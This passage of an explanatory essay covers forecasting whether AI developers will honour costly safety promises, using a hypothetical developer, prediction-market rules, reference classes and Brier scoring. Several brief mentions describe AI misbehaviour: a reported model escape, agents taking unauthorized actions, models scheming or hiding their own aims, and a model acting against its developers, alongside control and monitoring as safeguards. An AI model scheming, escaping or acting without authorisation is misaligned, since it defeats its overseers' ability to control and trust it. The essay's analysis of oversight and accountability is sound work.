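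Even the incident channel depends on each government's power over its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need a domestic system requiring major developers to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other. If OpenAI had told nobody in Washington about an escape, Washington could not have warned Beijing. State laws such as SB 53 partly meet this need, but they require reports to go to state officials and use definitions that the two national governments did not choose.

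The companies' conduct would be the hardest part to check from abroad. Beijing is unlikely to trust six American evaluators inside Anthropic, and Washington is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read Anthropic's training records. Each side could watch the other's data centres by satellite, but they would need an agreed way to tell what the computers were doing.

A promise of this kind can fail at any of the three stages. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that a government will still want the slowdown when it becomes expensive, a 70% chance that it can then impose it, and an 80% chance that the companies will then comply. The chance that this country delivers is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%. If the other country had the same chance and the two were independent, both would deliver about 8% of the time. The true chance of both delivering is probably between 8% and 28%, because each government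 would find it easier to continue if the other did and would be likely to stop if the other stopped.

An assessor would learn more from a national law requiring American developers to report incidents than from another summit, because the law would be evidence that the US government was both willing and able to burden its companies.

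## Turning the judgement into a probability

A forecaster can split a developer's promise into steps and give each step a probability, as with a government's promise of a slowdown. The forecast is useful only if people can agree afterwards on what happened, so the forecaster first has to write a question with a verifiable answer.

### Writing the question

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has promised not to release any model that reaches its "severe" threshold for hacking until an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. The question "Will Larkfield put safety first if its next model is dangerous?" is too vague for anyone to score a forecast. If Larkfield sold the model to 40 banks with some safeguards in place, its supporters could say it had put safety first by keeping a dangerous model from the public, and its critics could disagree because it had still sold the model.

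A better question fixes five things:

- Developer: Larkfield, or any company that takes it over.
- Promise: the wording in its safety framework on 1 December 2026, from a saved copy.
- Trigger: Larkfield states publicly that a model has reached the "severe" threshold.
- Deadline: the statement comes by 31 December 2027, and the judges consider what Larkfield does in the six months after it.
- Judges: three people, named before anyone makes a forecast, who publish their reasons.

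People could still argue about this version, but over narrower points, such as whether selling to 40 banks is a release, or whether the evaluator's confirmation counts if Larkfield withheld half the evidence. Larkfield might also rename its thresholds in March so that no model could ever reach "severe". The question writer can deal with these cases in advance, for instance by counting any access for paying customers as a release and any renamed threshold as a rewritten promise. The judges should also be free to answer "cannot be told", or they will have to guess.

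Real questions are often much looser. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Under the rules in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, one contract pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The rules set no minimum length for the pause, so stopping a small experiment for an afternoon might count. In January 2026 a trader complained that companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns, according to a saved copy of the trading page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*.

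The full rules accept evidence from the companies' own releases and from The New York Times, but the summary on the trading page names only the newspaper. If a company announced a pause and the newspaper did not report it, traders could disagree about whether the contract should pay. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a handbook for users of another exchange, rules that are broad or silent on technical points can lead to avoidable disputes.

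In August, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a pause that seems to fit Kalshi's wording. So does the partial pause reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay that is harder to classify. It moved pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei called the delay precautionary and said it could last longer if work on safety and security had not progressed enough. Anthropic continued its research and development on a smaller scale.

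A strict reader would object that Anthropic can't pause training it hasn't started, while a lenient one would say it had paused development of the model. Adding "or postponed" to the rules would have settled the point. The delay would not count in a well-written question about whether Anthropic honours its commitments, because Anthropic presented it as a precaution and had not declared that either condition in its policy applied. But it is evidence of willingness, and stronger evidence if Anthropic's earlier plans show it was otherwise ready to start in November.

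### Three steps

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance that Larkfield will declare by the deadline that a model has reached the threshold. If it does, there is a 0.6 chance that the promise will still have its original wording, and if so, a 0.7 chance that Larkfield will keep it. The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Assuming that the judges can always tell what happened, the same figures give a probability for each possible outcome.

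| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger never declared | 1 − 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Promise rewritten before it fell due | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Kept | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Broken | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.09 |

If Larkfield declares the trigger, the chance that it will honour the commitment is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. A newspaper that reported the chance as 70% would be leaving out the cases where Larkfield has already withdrawn the commitment, which are more than twice as likely as an open breach. Most readers would wrongly conclude that the forecaster expects Larkfield to keep its promise.

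The 0.21 can mislead in the other direction, because Larkfield might never build a model dangerous enough for the commitment to apply. It is best to publish the 0.42 together with the 0.5 chance that the trigger is declared.

Someone worried about the danger itself needs a different figure, the chance that Larkfield will declare the threshold reached and honour its promise if a model does reach it. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a Larkfield model will reach the threshold, and that Larkfield will never declare this by mistake. There is then a 0.2 chance that a model reaches the threshold without Larkfield declaring it, and the figure needed is 0.21 / 0.7, or 0.30.

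The later probabilities depend on the earlier steps. The 0.7 applies only where Larkfield could have rewritten its promise and chose not to, which is itself a good sign. A forecaster who lowers all three figures because they distrust Larkfield's managers may be counting the same distrust three times. If each figure is 0.1 too high, the product should be 0.12, and if each is 0.1 too low, it should be about 0.34. "About one in five" is therefore a more honest estimate than 21%.

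### Starting rates from other promises

Forecasts should start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability. No large set of AI safety promises exists, so forecasters have to borrow cases from other fields and adjust for the differences.

Political parties keep their pledges more often than most people expect. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Royed, Thomson and colleagues, 2017) used common definitions to study over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many of the parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges. Parties that governed alone had the highest rates, with or without a parliamentary majority. In coalitions, a party was most likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the post of chief executive and another governing party had made a similar pledge.

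A developer is a little like a party governing alone, because it needs no partner's votes to keep its word. It might also find a promise easier to keep if a rival has made the same one, since customers would have fewer alternatives. But a party often promises things its supporters want at taxpayers' expense, whereas a developer that withholds a model loses the revenue itself. A developer could also avoid a promise to pause by not declaring that the conditions for pausing have been met, which a party can't do with a pledge to cut a tax. The pledge study is therefore a better starting point for commitments such as publishing a framework than for a promise to pause.

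In a post about *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, the researchers say that most citizens doubt that parties keep their pledges, yet people can often tell accurately whether a party kept a specific one. The same may be true of AI developers, which is another reason to ask about a particular promise instead of a developer's general trustworthiness.

Companies' climate targets are a closer match. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, traced 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. They classed 633 as having achieved their targets and 88 as having failed, and could find no outcome for the other 320 (31%). Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes one target that disappeared. When 2020 arrived, the airline Finnair's financial statements did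 not mention its 2020 target, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

The success rate depends heavily on how a forecaster counts the missing companies. Leaving them out gives 88% (633 of 721), while counting them all as failures gives 61%. The 88% covers only the promises that were still visible at the end, so quoting it is much the same mistake as quoting 0.7 for Larkfield. Even 61% may overstate how often companies keep promises under pressure, since companies chose their own targets and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020.

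The companies that failed faced almost no consequences. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them, and none of the vanished targets. The researchers detected no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of press coverage. Announcing a new target, however, attracted wide attention, and rating agencies viewed it favourably.

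Like these targets, many AI safety promises are voluntary, and the company that made them controls most of the evidence about them. OpenAI's computing pledge resembles the 320, since outsiders still cannot establish its outcome. But a leading AI developer attracts far more scrutiny than a typical company with a climate target, so it would find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. A climate target also has a number and a year, and the company can spread the cost over a decade. A developer usually decides for itself whether its trigger has been met, and it may then face most of the loss within months.

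King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied an industry-wide promise by chemical companies. The American public's opinion of these companies had fallen steeply during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The members, who numbered about 180 by the time of the study, agreed to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

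The codes required companies to take certain actions but did not specify results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

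King and Lenox compared participants with other chemical companies to test two views of such programmes. Optimists believed that embarrassment before peers, shared values and the exchange of good methods would lead members to improve. Sceptics expected poor performers to join for the reputation and then do little. The results favoured the sceptics, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. They also warned that a common standard can hide bad companies by making them look like good ones.

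In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. An assessor who looked only at members' falling pollution might therefore have wrongly credited the promise. The industry replied that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

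Responsible Care does not give forecasters a percentage of promises kept, because companies did not promise to reduce pollution by a specific amount, and it is therefore hard to tell whether any of them broke their promise. It does suggest lowering the estimated probability that a company will honour a commitment when companies assess themselves and nobody can punish them. Frontier safety frameworks largely share this weakness, although California now requires large developers to follow the ones they publish. The American nuclear power industry has a stronger arrangement. King and Lenox report that its association has twice shown the government regulator its assessment of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. If an AI evaluator could do the same, forecasters would have good reason to raise their estimates.

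None of these studies directly supports the 0.7 for Larkfield. For the middle step, the developers' record is more relevant. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened promises about pausing or holding back models, so a 0.6 chance that such a promise will still be in force when its trigger is reached looks too high. A higher figure might be reasonable for a promise to have safeguards ready, because Anthropic introduced its protections against misuse in 2025 as it had said it would.

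### Forecasts about developers

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed forecast about *high-assurance safety cases*, which are structured, auditable arguments that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested that the total risk over a company's lifetime should be below 0.25%. If a company built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, he thought it had less than a 20% chance of succeeding in making a safety case of this kind. He also thought no company was likely to refrain from building the AI just because it couldn't make such a case.

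Part of his argument concerns ability. A company would need to protect its models from the world's most capable state hackers, which he did not expect any company to manage in four years. It would also have to show that a model was not *scheming*, or hiding aims of its own. He imagined that even if the available evidence looked very good, his estimate of that risk might fall only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would then require a twelvefold cut. A company could restrict and monitor a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it is scheming, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that no affordable version of this would cut the risk even tenfold.

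The rest concerns whether a company would be willing to pause. A pause long enough to solve these problems would probably last many years, and a company that paused alone would no longer be competitive. In most such cases, Greenblatt did not think a company more responsible than its rivals should pause, because it could reduce the danger from others by staying at the frontier. He expected company leaders to agree. He also pointed out that a company that meant to pause could explain its policy clearly and ask employees to hold the company to it. None had done so, which he took as some evidence that none would pause.

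His forecast would be difficult to settle, because experts may disagree about whether the risk from a model is 0.25% or ten times that. He partly dealt with this by specifying the estimates of safety researchers whom companies and governments respect. The pauses of 2026 do not contradict him, because they lasted weeks and he had allowed that some companies would probably hold back if somebody caught a model clearly acting against its developers. Anthropic's decision a year later to withdraw its promise to pause fits his argument well.

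Forecasting websites have put narrower questions to larger groups. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked volunteers on Metaculus to estimate the chances of pauses before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities. In January 2025 the question resolved "No" for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) had a stricter condition. One of the three had to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, for any length of time. The forecasters' combined estimate was 2.5% when 85 people had taken part, and it later fell to 0.1%. No publicly known decision by the three developers in 2025 met the condition. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*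 copied the question for traders using play money, who gave it 12% at one point and 4% later. In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), forecasters gave a 10% chance that at least three developers would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026.

Kalshi's contract has traded at 13%, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. A pause affecting any one model could satisfy Kalshi's rules, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus forecasters' 2.5%. On 10 October 2026, after the summer's incidents, Polymarket traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its postponement a month after that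 deadline.

Stricter wording can cause new problems. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* requires a concrete action before 2027, with safety as the stated primary reason. A very small number of traders put the chance at 25%. The company must have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or yearly revenue above $50 billion. A private company has a valuation but no market capitalisation, so traders could end up arguing about OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue instead of its conduct.

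All these questions are about pausing or limiting AI in general. A developer can pause without having promised to, or honour a promise about safeguards without pausing. The percentages are therefore not estimates of whether a developer will honour a particular costly commitment, and nobody should quote them that way.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If an assessor gives a 0.2 chance that a developer will pause and it doesn't, the score is (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04. If it does pause, the score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. An assessor's overall score is the average across their forecasts.

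A comparison between assessors is fair only if they answered the same question at about the same time. When the Metaculus estimate reached 0.1%, developers had less time left to pause than when it was 2.5%, so the later forecasters had an easier task.

An assessor is *well calibrated* if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A few cases can't establish this. Suppose that in 2023 one assessor had given each of the three developers in the first Metaculus question a 5% chance of pausing, and another had given each 20%. After three answers of "No", the first assessor scores much better (0.0025 against 0.04, where lower is better). But if the true chance was 20% for each developer and the cases were independent, all three answers would still be "No" 51% of the time (0.8³), so the result is very weak evidence about which assessor was right.

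The developers compete with one another and face the same governments, so their decisions are also linked. If the links were so strong that either all three would pause or none would, three answers of "No" would count as only one, and we would see them 80% of the time if the chance of a pause were 20%. It would take about 20 independent answers of "No" to make a 20% chance hard to believe, since it would produce that result only about 1% of the time. A handful of leading developers will not provide 20 independent tests of their most expensive promises any time soon.

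Splitting the forecast into steps helps a little. Judges can score whether Larkfield declared the trigger and whether it changed the promise, even if the company never reaches the point of keeping or breaking it. Assessors can also forecast smaller commitments that fall due sooner, such as whether each signatory of the White House Accord has hired an auditor by 31 December. This would build their record faster, but the record would mainly cover promises that require little sacrifice, so it would be sensible to publish it separately from their forecasts about those that require more.

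### When the company reads the forecast

A published forecast may change what the company does. If an assessor gives Larkfield a 0.42 chance of honouring its promise, staff and customers may ask why the figure is so low. Larkfield might then deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the promise, and go on to keep its word. The forecast would have a poor Brier score of 0.34 even though publishing it had done some good.

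A public forecast could also do harm. If everyone already expects Larkfield to break its promise, its managers have less reputation to lose by breaking it. A rival that has promised to hold back only if Larkfield does could use the forecast as a reason to withdraw. The emissions study suggests that many promises fail for lack of attention, in which case a public forecast is more likely to help. Lu and colleagues propose that companies set dates in advance for announcing whether they met their targets, as they do for profits. An assessor could similarly announce when it will next review each promise.

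Betting adds another motive, because people who can influence an event, or who know about it early, can make money from it. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports that a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 from bets tied to Trump's speeches. The American regulator had warned that a contract could be manipulated where its settlement "turns on the discrete conduct of a person". A decision to pause training is similar, because a few executives make it and their staff may know beforehand.

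Traders had exchanged only about $27,000 on Kalshi's AI contract by February 2026, far too little to influence a company's decision to stop training. An employee who knew that a pause was coming could still be tempted to bet on it. Kalshi bars the companies' staff, and anyone with important non-public information, from trading the contract, but insider betting is a growing problem. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

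An assessor who doesn't take bets can handle the company's reaction more directly by publishing a separate forecast for each step the company might take next. For Larkfield, the forecast might be 0.42 if nothing changes, 0.55 if it promises six months' notice before amending its framework, and 0.65 if it also deposits enough money to make a breach unprofitable. Larkfield can then see which steps would make its promise more believable, and the judges can score whichever forecast matches what it did.
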